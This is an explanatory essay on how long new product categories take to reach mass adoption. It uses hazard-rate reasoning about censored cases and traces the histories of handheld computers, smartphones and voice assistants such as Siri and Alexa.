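A product that has not spread may have failed for good, or it may only be slow. Smart glasses, for instance, have yet to reach most people, so their time to mass adoption is unknown, or "censored". Leaving such cases out of the data makes adoption look faster than it is.

Statisticians handle censored cases with two linked measures. The **hazard rate**, which Sood and Van den Bulte calculated year by year for their adoption curves, is the chance that an event happens during a period to a case that was still waiting when the period began. The **survival curve** gives the share of cases still waiting at each age. (Here "survival" means that the product has not yet launched, which is the opposite of what the word suggests in business.)

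Suppose inventors built ten prototypes, and three became products within five years. Two more are only five years old, so nobody knows whether they will launch. The other five are older, and two of them launched in years 6 to 10. The hazard rate is 3/10 for the first five years and 2/5 for the next five, so the estimated share still not launched after ten years is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Leaving out the two young prototypes would give 3/8, or 38%. Treating them as if they had already gone ten years without launching would give 5/10, or 50%. The hazard method counts their first five years and assumes they will then launch at the same rate as the older ones.

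The same calculation works for the 32 products in Kohli and colleagues' data. Fourteen launched within five years of their last patent. Of the 18 that had not, seven (39%) launched in the next five years.

That figure applies only to products that were certain to succeed. The correction here assumes, for illustration, that half of all candidates ever succeed, so there are 32 that never do in addition to the 32 on the list. Success means going on sale in a version that later sells well, so a product that went on sale and flopped, like the Picturephone, counts as still waiting.

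| Years since last patent | Launched in the period | Successes waiting at the start | Hazard, successes only | All candidates waiting at the start | Hazard, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 14 | 32 | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| 6–10 | 7 | 18 | 39% | 50 | 14% |
| 11–15 | 8 | 11 | 73% | 43 | 19% |
| 16–20 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 35 | 3% |
| Over 20 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 34 | 6% |

The hazard for successes must end at 100%, because every product on the list eventually launched. A forecaster using that column would conclude that a product that has waited long enough is almost sure to arrive. When failures are included, a long wait is a bad sign. Of the 43 candidates still waiting after year 10, only 11 (26%) will ever succeed.

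### How much the answer depends on the failure rate

The 50% was an assumption, and other values are easy to try. Let s be the share of candidates that ever succeed, and S(t) the share of eventual successes still waiting after t years. The candidates still waiting consist of sS(t) future successes and 1 − s that will never succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is

sS(t) / [sS(t) + 1 − s]

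After ten years S is 11/32, or 0.344. With s = 0.5 the chance is 0.172 / (0.172 + 0.5), which is again 26%. Chandrasekaran and Tellis used the same idea to study sales drops. In their "split-population" model, a share of cases never experiences the event, and they estimated that share from the data instead of assuming it.

| Share of candidates that ever succeed | Chance if still waiting after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
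|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 76% | 46% |
| 75% | 63% | 51% | 22% |
| 50% | 36% | 26% | 9% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 1% |

After ten years without a launch, a product's chance of success is anywhere from 4% to 76%, depending on what share of products succeed in the first place, which can't be calculated from a list of successes. The list does show that the ten-year wait cuts the odds of success to about a third of what they were at the start, whatever the starting share. The last column is much less reliable because only three of the 32 products took more than 15 years.

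Counting the failures also lengthens the median wait from working prototype to mass adoption. The median was seven years for the successes alone. If three-quarters of candidates succeed, it is 11 years for all candidates. If fewer than half succeed, there is no median, because more than half never reach mass adoption.

These figures are probably too pessimistic about products still in development. Kohli and colleagues measure the wait from the last patent before launch, which nobody can identify until the product launches. A product that has waited ten years since one patent may receive another next year, and its wait by this measure would then restart from zero. Someone judging an unlaunched product is likely to count from an early prototype instead, and eventual successes take longer when counted from there. If 60% of them were still waiting after ten years, instead of 34%, the 26% would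 become 38%.

### How often new kinds of product fail

The calculation needs the share of new product categories that fail, and no study measures it well. Published failure rates mostly count something else:

| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 33% to 35% | New products in general, in a 1982 study by the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton |
| 40% to 90%, depending on the category | New products in general |
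| 70% to 90% | US packaged goods that leave the shelves within 12 months |
| 47% | Firms that were first to sell in a category |
| 67% | The same, for durable goods only |

The two middle ranges come from Gourville (2006), in *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers*. Most packaged goods are new brands of familiar things, so their failure is weak evidence of whether a new kind of device will spread. The last two rows are from Golder and Tellis, who counted a firm as a failure when its brand left the category. They studied only well-established categories, so every type of product in their sample succeeded, even when the pioneering firm failed. Gourville cites a 47% failure rate among first movers to support the statement that most category-creating products are unsuccessful, but that figure is less than half and measures the failure of companies, not products.

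Golder and Tellis expected pioneering to be even riskier in categories that never became established, but they did not study any. Lists of failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because they don't count successes. Benskin and colleagues collected 19 failures, mainly from press coverage, and attributed eight to a lack of demand and six to poor performance, but they warn against generalising from these cases. They define a failure as a product that fell short of its company's expectations, which covers the Segway but also the Samsung Galaxy Note 7, a smartphone with a faulty design in a thriving category.

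A sound estimate would need a list made before anyone knew which products would succeed. Researchers could take every new kind of product shown at a trade fair in a single year and follow each one for decades. Until someone does this, the 50% figure is a placeholder, and forecasters should try several values.

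## Why did smartphones spread so long after the first handheld computers?

Handheld computers failed several times before they spread. The British company Psion began selling its Organiser, a pocket computer for addresses and notes, in 1984. Several devices that tried to do more failed in the early 1990s. The Palm Pilot sold well from 1996 but never reached most people. Handheld computing spread as a feature of the mobile phone. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), half of American adults owned a smartphone by January 2013. That was about 20 years after IBM first showed a phone with a touchscreen and email.

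### Organisers and the Newton

By the early 1990s, electronic organisers, which had small keyboards and stored contacts and appointments, were a modest but steady business. According to LINK Resources' *1993 Market for Smart Handheld Devices up 30%* (1994), suppliers shipped 594,000 high-end organisers in the United States in 1992. Apple and several rivals wanted to sell a more ambitious device, the personal digital assistant (PDA). It would be a pen-operated computer that could read handwriting and let its owner communicate with other people.

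Apple began work on its handheld computer, the Newton, in 1987 and spent $100 million on it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Discontinued the Newton 25 Years Ago Today* (2023). Its chief executive, John Sculley, showed a prototype in May 1992, and the first model, the MessagePad, went on sale in August 1993 for about $700 to $950.

Early PDA sales were better than forecasters had expected. In June 1993, BIS Strategic Decisions' *Early Adopters Will Push PDA Sales To 65,000 In 1993* (1993) forecast sales of 65,000 for all makers that year. Apple's *Newton MessagePad Sales Exceed 50,000* (1993) reported 50,000 sales for Apple alone by the end of September, and LINK Resources counted 160,000 PDAs shipped to distributors in the last five months of the year.

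Enthusiasts bought Apple's Newton in its first weeks, but few other people followed, and demand collapsed. Apple shipped only 60,000 handhelds in 1994, against 280,000 for Sharp and 220,000 for Psion, according to figures from the research firm Dataquest that Manson (1996) posted in an online forum. Cult of Mac puts the Newton's total sales at 150,000 to 300,000.

David MacNeill, a journalist who had tested the Newton before its release, listed its faults in *Why Did Apple Kill Newton?* (1998), a few months after Apple discontinued it. The handwriting software could recognise only words from a list of 10,000, and a memory bug made recognition worse unless the user regularly reset the machine. The MessagePad was too big for most pockets, its four AAA batteries were too weak, its glass screen had no cover, and it had no wireless connection. Gaston Bastiaens, who had run the Newton group, told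 MacNeill that two-way wireless had always been part of the plan but that the networks were still a couple of years away.

Apple fixed many of these faults. The MessagePad 2000 of early 1997 ran at 162 MHz, about eight times the speed of the original, and came with a word processor, an email program and a web browser. But it cost $1,100 and was larger than the first model. Apple ended the line on 27 February 1998, after Steve Jobs had returned and begun to cut costs. Some of MacNeill's sources estimated that Apple spent a total of a billion dollars on the Newton and recovered about a quarter of it.

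### General Magic and the IBM Simon

General Magic, a company that former Macintosh developers spun out of Apple in 1990, wrote software for handheld communicators that other firms would build. Sony's Magic Link, the first of these devices, went on sale in September 1994 for $995. According to Sony (1994), it weighed 550 grams, ran for up to three hours on six AAA batteries and could send email and faxes. It needed a telephone socket to go online.

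Motorola's Envoy cost $1,500 and had a radio modem. Its network was slow and patchy, and data fees could reach $400 a month or more, according to the historian Allison Marsh in IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*. Fewer than 3,000 Magic Links sold, most of them to family and friends, according to AppleInsider's *'General Magic' tells story of Apple vets who created a smartphone*.

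General Magic also offered an early form of software agent, small programs that users could send into an AT&T network to act on their behalf. In 1994 these agents could screen, route and deliver messages, and General Magic promised that they would later shop and look up urgent information. The agents depended on shops and travel companies joining AT&T's network. General Magic had not anticipated the World Wide Web, which any business could join without AT&T.

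IBM's Simon came closest to a modern smartphone. The engineer Frank Canova proposed it in 1992, and a team of five had 14 weeks to turn his laboratory work into a prototype for that November's Comdex trade show, according to *From the Simon to the BlackBerry*, a chapter of Elizabeth Woyke's history of the smartphone. The prototype made calls and sent email in front of an audience. It also displayed share prices, weather, maps and news, but these were static images. Canova had scanned the share prices from a newspaper because no service existed to supply them, as he explains in *Simon History*, his archive of the project. By the definitions used earlier, the phone and email functions were a working prototype, but the live information was only a concept.

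IBM left those features out of the product. The telephone company BellSouth announced the Simon in November 1993 and put it on sale in August 1994, several months late, for $899 with a contract. It weighed 510 grams, and its battery lasted at most an hour of calls. Harry McCracken, who reviewed it for *InfoWorld* in 1994, recalls in Fast Company's *How IBM invented the smartphone, then abandoned it* that it could take ten seconds to respond. Users had to turn the phone on its side to type.

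BellSouth cut the Simon's price to $600, then dropped it in February 1995 because of poor sales. IBM was developing a smaller successor, code-named Neon, whose display rotated when the user tilted the phone. Progress on the Neon then stopped, largely because a company reorganisation moved the work from Florida to North Carolina without the original engineers.

### How many Simons were sold?

Most accounts say the Simon sold about 50,000 units, including those by Canova, McCracken and the Science Museum in London. Business Insider's *The world's first smartphone, Simon, was created 15 years before the iPhone* credits the number to *Bloomberg Businessweek*. None of these four cites a sales record from IBM or BellSouth, so the number may come from one article that the others repeated.

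An older reference work, Lexikon Services' *Simon Cellular Phone/PDA* (copyright 2000), gives a very different number, with only about 2,000 phones produced, and adds that most went back to BellSouth to be destroyed. Gizmodo's *Simon, the Original Smartphone, Turns 20 Today* combines versions of both accounts, reporting that 50,000 were sold and that IBM later recalled and destroyed most of them.

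The larger figure is surprising but possible. It would mean that BellSouth sold nearly as many Simons in six months, in 15 states, as Apple shipped Newtons in all of 1994. It also has the better source, since Canova led the design, although he wrote his account some 25 years later and may have taken the number from the press. It could also include phones that customers returned. Even 50,000 phones would have reached fewer than one in 3,000 American adults, so the dispute doesn't change the date of takeoff.

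### Why the Pilot sold and the Newton did not

Palm, Jeff Hawkins's small company, had helped create the Zoomer, a slow and expensive PDA that flopped. Hawkins then designed the Pilot, which did much less. He carved a block of wood to the size he wanted, carried it around and pretended to take notes on it in meetings. The Pilot went on sale in March 1996 for $299. It weighed 160 grams, fitted in a shirt pocket, ran for weeks on two AAA batteries and held 750 addresses and a year of appointments. Palm sold a million in 18 months.

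The Computer History Museum's *The PalmPilot* attributes the Pilot's success to Palm treating the handheld as an accessory to a personal computer, whereas others had tried to replace the computer. One button in the Pilot's cradle copied the calendar and address book to or from a PC. Without this function, called HotSync, a new owner had to enter every address by hand. Buxton considers HotSync the key difference, because other devices were also simple and had a clear purpose (Buxton, in *Palm Pilot*). Apple had offered a kit for connecting the Newton to a Macintosh since September 1993, but it was sold separately and the Windows version arrived later.

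Palm also avoided the Newton's handwriting problem by having users learn Graffiti, an alphabet of simplified letters that the Pilot could read reliably. Apple could have built a device similar in size and price. According to Bastiaens, its engineers had designed a one-chip pocket Newton for release in 1995, but Apple never sold it.

The Pilot improved on the Newton in size, price, battery life, handwriting and connection to a PC all at once, so its sales alone can't show which of these mattered most. Psion's organisers had keyboards and outsold the Newton by more than three to one in 1994, which suggests that buyers didn't need handwriting recognition. The Pilot had no wireless connection either, although almost everyone in the industry had thought this essential. In 1993, BIS forecast that PDA sales would pass half a million a year in 1996 or 1997, and that rapid growth would have to wait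 for cheap wireless data. The Pilot had about half of the market for standard handhelds in 1996, according to Dataquest (1997), and sold more than 350,000 units that year, which implies a market of nearly 700,000. Sales therefore passed half a million about when BIS had forecast, but before cheap wireless data had arrived.

Palm boasted that the Pilot had spread faster than the IBM PC, the Macintosh and the microwave oven. That comparison has the start-date problem described earlier, because it measures the Pilot's spread from 1996, when pocket organisers had already been on sale for 12 years and Palm's own first attempt had failed.

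### Why PDAs never reached most people

A million Pilots could have reached at most about 1% of American households. The market kept growing but remained small. About two million PDAs sold in Europe in 2000 and about as many in Asia outside Japan, according to Rugged PC Review's *Past and Future of Pen Computing* (2002), while PC makers shipped 30 million machines in a single quarter of 2001.

The Pilot was most useful to people who already kept their contacts and calendar on a PC, which limited its market because most American households still had no computer in 1997. Even for PC users, it replaced a paper diary that cost a few dollars. It was also a second device to carry for the growing number of people who already had a mobile phone. In terms of the Bass model, the PDA had a small pool of potential adopters.

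Some people in the industry saw early that handheld computers needed to help people communicate. "Nobody needs a PDA, but everyone needs to communicate," said Bill Ablondi of BIS in 1993. In September 1994 the publisher of Microprocessor Report, a trade newsletter, argued that the early devices had failed because the technology was immature, not because the idea was bad. He predicted that people would pay a few hundred dollars for a compact, easy device that combined an address book, a calendar, notes and email anywhere, and perhaps a phone. He described the smartphone quite accurately, but he expected the market for it to become one of the biggest of the 1990s.

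### BlackBerry, the iPhone and the App Store

Phone makers and PDA makers approached the smartphone from opposite directions. Nokia's 9000 Communicator of 1996 was a phone that opened to show a keyboard. Ericsson's R380, which went on sale in 2000, was the first phone marketed as a smartphone. Research In Motion launched the BlackBerry in 1999 as an email pager with a tiny keyboard that people could type on quickly, and added calls in 2002. Handspring, started by Palm's founders, put a phone into a Palm-style organiser and called it the Treo.

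These products succeeded mainly at work. By 2006, 40% of the thousand largest American companies were using Treos, according to PalmInfocenter's *Palm Celebrates 10-year Anniversary of the Pilot*. The BlackBerry had about eight million subscribers worldwide in early 2007. Employers often paid for the phone and data plan, and email justified the cost. Most private buyers had no comparable reason to pay for mobile data, and web browsing on these phones was poor.

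Apple put the iPhone on sale in June 2007, at $499 or $599 with a two-year contract from AT&T. It had a 3.5-inch glass screen that responded to several fingers at once, and a browser that displayed ordinary web pages. It had no fast 3G connection, and users could not install other companies' programs. Under Woyke's general definition, a smartphone must have an open system on which users can install outside developers' applications. By that test, the iPhone became a smartphone only in July 2008, when Apple opened the App Store with about 500 programs.

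The iPhone came 13 years after the Simon, which happens to be the average gap Golder and Tellis found between pioneers and early market leaders.

### When smartphones took off

Pew first asked about smartphones in May 2011, when 35% of American adults said they owned one. The share was 51% in January 2013 and at least 53% in every later survey. It reached 77% in 2016 and has stayed at 91% since 2024. The date when ownership passed 50% is uncertain by a few months, because surveys in 2012 ranged from 39% to 46% and some owners weren't sure what kind of phone they had.

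Smartphones took off before Pew's series began, so the date has to be estimated. One way is to fit a simple S-curve with a ceiling of 91% to two of Pew's early figures and follow it back to 1.7%, the average penetration at takeoff for the post-war products Golder and Tellis studied. A curve through the May 2011 and January 2013 figures reaches 1.7% in 2003. With February 2012 (45%) as the second point, it reaches 1.7% in 2005. Both dates are rough because the curve has to be extended back six to eight years, but the number of BlackBerry subscribers supports them, since 1.7% of American adults in 2007 was fewer than four million people.

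If this is right, smartphones took off among business users before the iPhone. The development phase, from the Simon's prototype to its sale, lasted less than two years. The adaptation phase then lasted about 9 to 11 years, and the diffusion phase another 8 to 10. Compared with the averages Ortt and Egyedi found for 50 products, development was unusually quick and the wait after the first sale somewhat long.

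The table gives the lag from each possible starting point, in differences between calendar years, which can be off by up to a year.

| Starting point | Year | Years to the iPhone, 2007 | Years to half of US adults, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola shows a handheld mobile phone | 1973 | 34 | 40 |
| Psion Organiser on sale | 1984 | 23 | 29 |
| Newton and Simon prototypes shown | 1992 | 15 | 21 |
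| Newton on sale | 1993 | 14 | 20 |
| Simon on sale | 1994 | 13 | 19 |
| Palm Pilot on sale | 1996 | 11 | 17 |
| Ericsson R380 on sale | 2000 | 7 | 13 |
| iPhone on sale | 2007 | 0 | 6 |
| App Store opens | 2008 | – | 5 |

1992 is the best starting point for a forecast because the IBM Simon's prototype was the first to combine a phone with a general-purpose handheld computer. Counting from the iPhone gives six years to mass adoption, but that measures only how fast one successful design and its imitators spread. It leaves out the previous 15 years, which other companies had spent on designs that mostly failed.

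Smartphones also had an advantage over PDAs because buyers could replace a phone they already carried, charged and paid for every month. In early 2012, 88% of American adults owned a mobile phone.

### Did Apple only make existing parts good enough?

It is mostly true that Apple invented little of the technology in the iPhone, which is often described as simply the first phone good enough for ordinary people. Researchers had developed multitouch, the ability to sense several fingers at once, by the early 1980s (Buxton, 2009, *The Mad Dash Toward Touch Technology*). In 1984, Casio sold a watch for under $100 that recognised digits drawn on its face with a finger. IBM's Simon phone had icons for its programs and an on-screen keyboard that predicted the next letter. The iPhone's screen had the same resolution, 320 by 480 pixels, as that of Sony's Magic Link in 1994, although the Magic Link showed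 only four shades of grey.

In 2007, a mass-produced phone first came with a multitouch screen and software designed around it. LG had begun selling a phone with a finger-operated glass screen a few months earlier, but that screen tracked only one finger. Multitouch let people enlarge part of a web page by spreading two fingers, which made pages designed for computers readable on a small screen.

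Other parts had existed for years but were too expensive or too large for a smartphone. In 1994 Sony charged $219.95 for a card with one megabyte of memory. At that price, the four gigabytes in the cheapest iPhone would have cost about $900,000. The types of memory differ, but no plausible correction would make the iPhone affordable in 1994. The table shows how much the devices themselves had improved.

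| Device | On sale | Launch price | Weight | Battery life | Mobile data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1994 | $899 with contract | 510 g | 1 hour of calls | Dial-up over an analogue phone network |
| Magic Link | 1994 | $995 | 550 g | 3 hours of use on AAA cells | None |
| Pilot 1000 | 1996 | $299 | 160 g | Weeks | None |
| iPhone | 2007 | $499 with contract | 135 g | 8 hours of calls | About 100 kilobits per second |
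| iPhone 3G | 2008 | $199 with contract | 133 g | 5 hours of calls on 3G | Up to 3.6 megabits per second |

The second half of the account is weakened by the difficulty of defining "good enough" in advance. McCracken criticised the Simon for lacking cut-and-paste, but the iPhone also lacked it for its first two years. The MessagePad 2000 was far better than the first Newton and still failed. If "good enough" means whatever quality the successful product had, it can't explain why that product succeeded.

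The account also leaves out the networks and online services that smartphones depend on. A perfect copy of the iPhone's hardware would have had little to connect to in 1994. At the Envoy's 4,800 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte web page would have taken nearly three minutes to load. The first iPhone needed about eight seconds on AT&T's network, and less over Wi-Fi at home. Canova had to fake the news, weather and maps on his 1992 prototype, but by 2007 thousands of websites supplied them free.

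Mobile carriers had changed their prices too. Data for the Envoy could cost $400 a month, while AT&T's cheapest iPhone plan cost $60 a month and included unlimited data. Carriers also covered more of the phone's price. According to the Mobile Phone Museum's *IBM* entry, the Simon cost $1,099 without a contract and $895 with a two-year contract, a saving of about 19%. In 2008, AT&T sold the iPhone 3G for $599 without a contract and $199 with one, a saving of two-thirds.

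Buyers repaid most of that discount through their monthly bills. By late 2007, the price of the 8 GB first iPhone had dropped to $399, for a total of about $1,840 over two years with the cheapest plan. The iPhone 3G cost $199 but needed a plan of about $70 a month, for a two-year total of about $1,880. The new phone cost slightly more overall, but buyers paid $200 less up front.

Sales rose sharply with the iPhone 3G. Apple reported selling 6.9 million iPhones in the three months to September 2008, more than the 6.1 million first-generation phones it had sold in total. The screen had barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that hardware quality alone had held buyers back. But within a few weeks Apple had introduced a faster connection, a lower initial price and the App Store, and had launched in many more countries, so the sales figures don't show how much each change contributed.

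## Why did voice assistants reach many people but stay limited to simple tasks?

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is a program that carries out spoken requests. Most American adults use one, mainly to play music, check the weather, set timers and switch on lights. Apple, Amazon and others hoped their assistants would also run errands, such as shopping or booking a table. Few people have used them that way, although speech recognition is over 70 years old.

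### From Audrey to the Echo

In 1952 Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built Audrey, the first speech recogniser. It understood only the ten spoken digits, and its electronics filled a rack six feet high. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Biddulph, Balashek and Davis, 1952) reported an accuracy of 97% to 99% for a single speaker, but engineers had to adjust the circuit for each new voice. The Computer History Museum's curator gives a lower figure of 90%, and only for the inventor's own voice (Spicer, 2021, *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*).

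In 1961 IBM showed a smaller machine, the Shoebox, which it had no plans to sell. The Shoebox recognised the digits and six command words, such as "plus" and "subtotal", and operated an adding machine to do the sums. IBM's *Speech recognition* calls it the world's first speech-recognition system, but Audrey came earlier.

Vocabularies then grew quickly, as Spicer describes. In 1971 the American defence research agency DARPA began funding a five-year effort to recognise 1,000 words, and Carnegie Mellon's Harpy program reached that target in 1976. By about 1985, IBM's Tangora, a dictation system for office workers, could recognise up to 20,000 words. In 1987 another Carnegie Mellon program, Sphinx-I, became the first to recognise continuous speech without training on the speaker's voice.

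Consumers could buy speech recognition from 1984, when the British Apricot personal computer came with software from Dragon Systems. The company's 1997 program, NaturallySpeaking, took dictation at 100 words a minute and sold very well, although each owner had to train it. By 2017, neural networks had cut the error rate to roughly 5%, about the same as a human listener's.

Audrey's error rate was lower than that, by its builders' account, but it had to recognise only ten words from one speaker. An error rate means little without knowing the vocabulary and the range of speakers. Most of the progress over those 65 years was in how many words a machine could recognise, from how many people and at what speed.

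Apple launched Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, 59 years after Audrey, 50 after the Shoebox and 14 after NaturallySpeaking. Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker that people control by talking to Alexa, in November 2014.

Apple's 1987 video Knowledge Navigator shows a concept, not a working prototype, though some histories start with it instead. In the video, a professor talks to an assistant on a tablet, which manages his diary, finds research papers and calls a colleague. Apple staged this with actors and had no machine that could do these things. Counting from the video gives a lag of 24 years to Siri, while counting from *Star Trek*, whose crew talked to their ship's computer in 1966, would give 45.

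### Phone assistants passed half, but smart speakers stalled

Assistants spread mostly on phones that people already owned. In spring 2017, 46% of American adults used a voice assistant on some device, according to Pew Research Center's *Nearly half of Americans use digital voice assistants, mostly on their smartphones*, while 42% used one on a phone and 8% on a stand-alone device such as the Echo. National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* reports that 51% of online adults used a phone assistant in 2020 and 56% in 2022, when 62% of all adults used an assistant on some device. Phone assistants therefore reached mass adoption between 2017 and 2020, six to nine years after Siri's launch. This is a loose measure of adoption because the survey asked whether people "ever" used an assistant.

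Smart speakers spread quickly for four years and then almost stopped. The table compares smart speaker and smartphone ownership among Americans aged 12 and over, using data from Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026). Each row starts in the first year of Edison's series.

| Years since start of series | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
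| Smartphone, from 2009 | 10% | 14% | 31% | 44% | 53% | 61% | 71% | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| Smart speaker, from 2017 | 7% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 39% |

Smart speaker ownership rose 26 percentage points between 2017 and 2021 but only two in the next four years. Amazon seems to have expected the slowdown. Documents that Bloomberg saw in 2021 described the market as past "its growth phase" and forecast 1.2% growth in the following years, according to Tech Monitor. Amazon disputed that Alexa's growth was slowing. In Edison's figures, ownership then grew about 1.5% a year until 2025, close to the forecast.

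Smart speaker ownership rose by four percentage points in 2026, the largest gain since 2021, according to SSRS's *The Power of Audio* (2026). Some of that gain may be noise, because a survey a month later found that 35% of adults had one (Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026)). The figure is higher for households, with Parks Associates finding a smart speaker or smart display in half of American homes with internet access, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

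Smart speakers probably stalled because people who did not already own one did not want one. In 2017, 46% of non-owners told National Public Media that they were "not at all likely" to buy one in the next six months, and by 2022 that share had risen to 62%. As with the PDA, the pool of potential buyers was far smaller than the population. Lack of interest was also the most common reason people gave Pew in 2017 for not using any voice assistant, cited by 61% of non-users, compared with 27% who were concerned about privacy and 18% who found assistants too complicated.

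### What people ask for

Logs are the best evidence of how people use voice assistants, because people don't remember their requests accurately. Tawfiq Ammari and researchers from Mozilla and Yahoo collected 259,164 commands from 82 Alexa users and 88 Google Home users between 2015 and 2017. According to Mozilla, the three largest categories on both devices were music, searches and control of household devices such as lights. Household devices accounted for about 17% of Alexa commands and 10% of Google Home commands. Jokes, weather reports, timers and alarms were also common.

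Surveys and interviews from other years and countries found similar uses. In an early survey of owners reported by MediaPost, 63% played music, and ordering products ranked last among ten uses. Children surveyed for *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) picked music most often, with 40% of their selections, followed by asking questions with 20%. People interviewed in Saudi Arabia for *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025) used voice assistants to cool rooms before entering them, check the weather and set reminders to take medicine.

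Someone can rely on a voice assistant every day without giving it complicated tasks. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome for nine months. This user made roughly 600 to 850 requests in a typical month, with no sign of losing interest, and used Alexa mainly for entertainment and practical everyday support. A single case can't show how typical this is.

Many new owners lost interest early. In Bloomberg's *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?*, Anand (2021) reported from Amazon's internal data that in some years, 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by their second week. Amazon strongly disputed Bloomberg's account, according to *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021).

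National Public Media's survey is the main evidence that use has widened. Smart speaker owners reported doing an average of 7.5 different types of task a week in 2017 and 12.4 in 2022. The share of assistant users who gave voice commands at least once a day rose from 46% in winter 2019 to 57% in spring 2022. The increase may well be real, but National Public Media sells advertising for American public radio, so it has an interest in showing that voice use is growing.

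But counting task types gives a restaurant order the same weight as a joke and doesn't show how often people did either. Most items on the survey's list take a single step, such as checking the time, playing a podcast or adding something to a shopping list. A person can go from seven such tasks to twelve without asking an assistant to run an errand. New owners in 2022 gave the same top three reasons for getting a speaker as owners in 2017: listening to music, asking questions without typing, and having a fun new gadget.

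The narrow range of uses was expensive for Amazon, which had sold speakers cheaply in the hope that people would use them to shop. A former senior employee recalled worrying that "We've built a smart timer." Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents. That figure also covers Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and video doorbells, so Alexa's share is unclear. When Amazon planned about 10,000 corporate and technology layoffs in November 2022, the devices division was due to lose the most jobs (Fortune (2022)).

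### Why the requests stayed simple

Errors matter more in long tasks than in short ones. In Ammari's logs, about 11% of Alexa entries and 17% of Google Home entries were requests that the device had not understood or conversations that it had mistaken for commands. If each step works 89% of the time, a five-step task succeeds only 56% of the time (0.89⁵). At 95% per step, it succeeds 77% of the time. These figures are rough, because some of the logged errors were never requests and a user can repeat a step that fails. Still, an assistant that is reliable enough to play music may be too unreliable to plan a trip.

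Users noticed the errors. Only 39% of those Pew surveyed in 2017 said that assistants responded accurately most of the time.

Voice assistants could also fail when they recognized the words correctly. One man in Ammari's study asked the speaker in his kitchen to "turn the light off", and nothing happened until he said "turn the kitchen light off". The speaker had probably recognized his first request, but it needed the name of the light. Such failures may explain why people still used voice assistants for simple tasks after speech recognition had come close to human accuracy.

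People also had trouble finding out what an assistant could do. A phone shows its apps on the screen, but a speaker has no menu, so owners must guess what to ask for or read about it elsewhere. According to documents described by Tech Monitor, most Alexa users discovered half of the features they would ever use within three hours of activating the device. Most used it only to play music, set a timer and turn on lights. Owners of devices with screens were more likely to use them at least once a week, which fits this explanation, though keener users may have been more likely to buy a device with a screen.

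Amazon let outside developers add functions, called skills, but owners generally had to know that a skill existed and say its name to use it. Having the speaker suggest features aloud is not a good solution. In National Public Media's 2022 survey, about 41% of owners had heard their speaker recommend a feature unprompted, and most of them found it at least a little annoying.

Errands are also riskier because a mistake can cost money. A listener can stop the wrong song in a second, but if Alexa orders the wrong shoes, someone has to send them back. On a speaker without a screen, the buyer can't see the product or check the order before agreeing to it. An assistant also needs permission to use someone's account with a shop or restaurant, and a way to confirm that the person speaking is allowed to spend the money. These obstacles probably help explain why ordering came last in the early survey.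 This explanation is harder to test than the others, because logs don't record requests that people never make.

### One product, two adoption dates

Almost every smartphone comes with a voice assistant, and about nine in ten Americans own a smartphone, so access is close to universal. The date of mass adoption depends on what counts as the assistant's main function. If it is answering short spoken requests, more than half of American adults were using voice assistants by about 2020. If it is running errands, as in Knowledge Navigator, mass adoption has not happened, and the voice assistant is a censored case like the ones described earlier.

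Home computers had a milder gap between reach and use, since many adults who lived with one did not use it. Surveys could measure that gap by asking whether people used the computer. The same question hides the gap for voice assistants, because someone who sets one egg timer a week counts as a user. A forecaster who wants to know when people will hand over errands has to count how many they already hand over.

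### Alexa and Siri with large language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, address some of these problems because they can interpret a request in almost any wording, so users no longer need to learn the right phrase. In 2025, Amazon began offering Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on such models. By October 2026 it was free for all members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service, on Echo devices, tablets, the web and Amazon's app (Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). It reached Japan on 29 October 2026, where it is free during early access and will then cost 3,000 yen a month for people without Prime, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

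Apple has taken longer. In June 2024 it showed a new Siri that would act across a user's apps, but in March 2025 it postponed the release. In January 2026 it announced that it would use Google's Gemini models for the new version.

At Amazon's launch event in Tokyo, described in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a manager demonstrated Alexa+ by asking it to recommend rainwear, add the second item to her shopping basket, and book a table for four at her favourite restaurant. The figures she gave for actual use in Japan were about simpler tasks. In the year before the event, Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions and played over 520 million hours of music on Echo devices. Customers had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years, so smart-home control made up roughly a quarter of interactions, if use was steady and each action counts as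 one interaction.

The largest user number is for Alexa for Shopping, an assistant for Amazon's store, which more than 400 million people used within a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Echo speakers never attracted nearly as many shoppers. But the number does not measure use of Alexa+, and asking an assistant about a product is different from letting it make the purchase. The share of people who let an assistant complete an order or booking more than once would be better evidence of wider use.

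Better language models may help an assistant understand requests, but it can act on an outside service, such as a shop, only if that service allows it. Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta that shopped on customers' behalf, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described outside shopping agents as "still not great, nor more convenient".

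## How long have smart glasses been waiting, and are they taking off?
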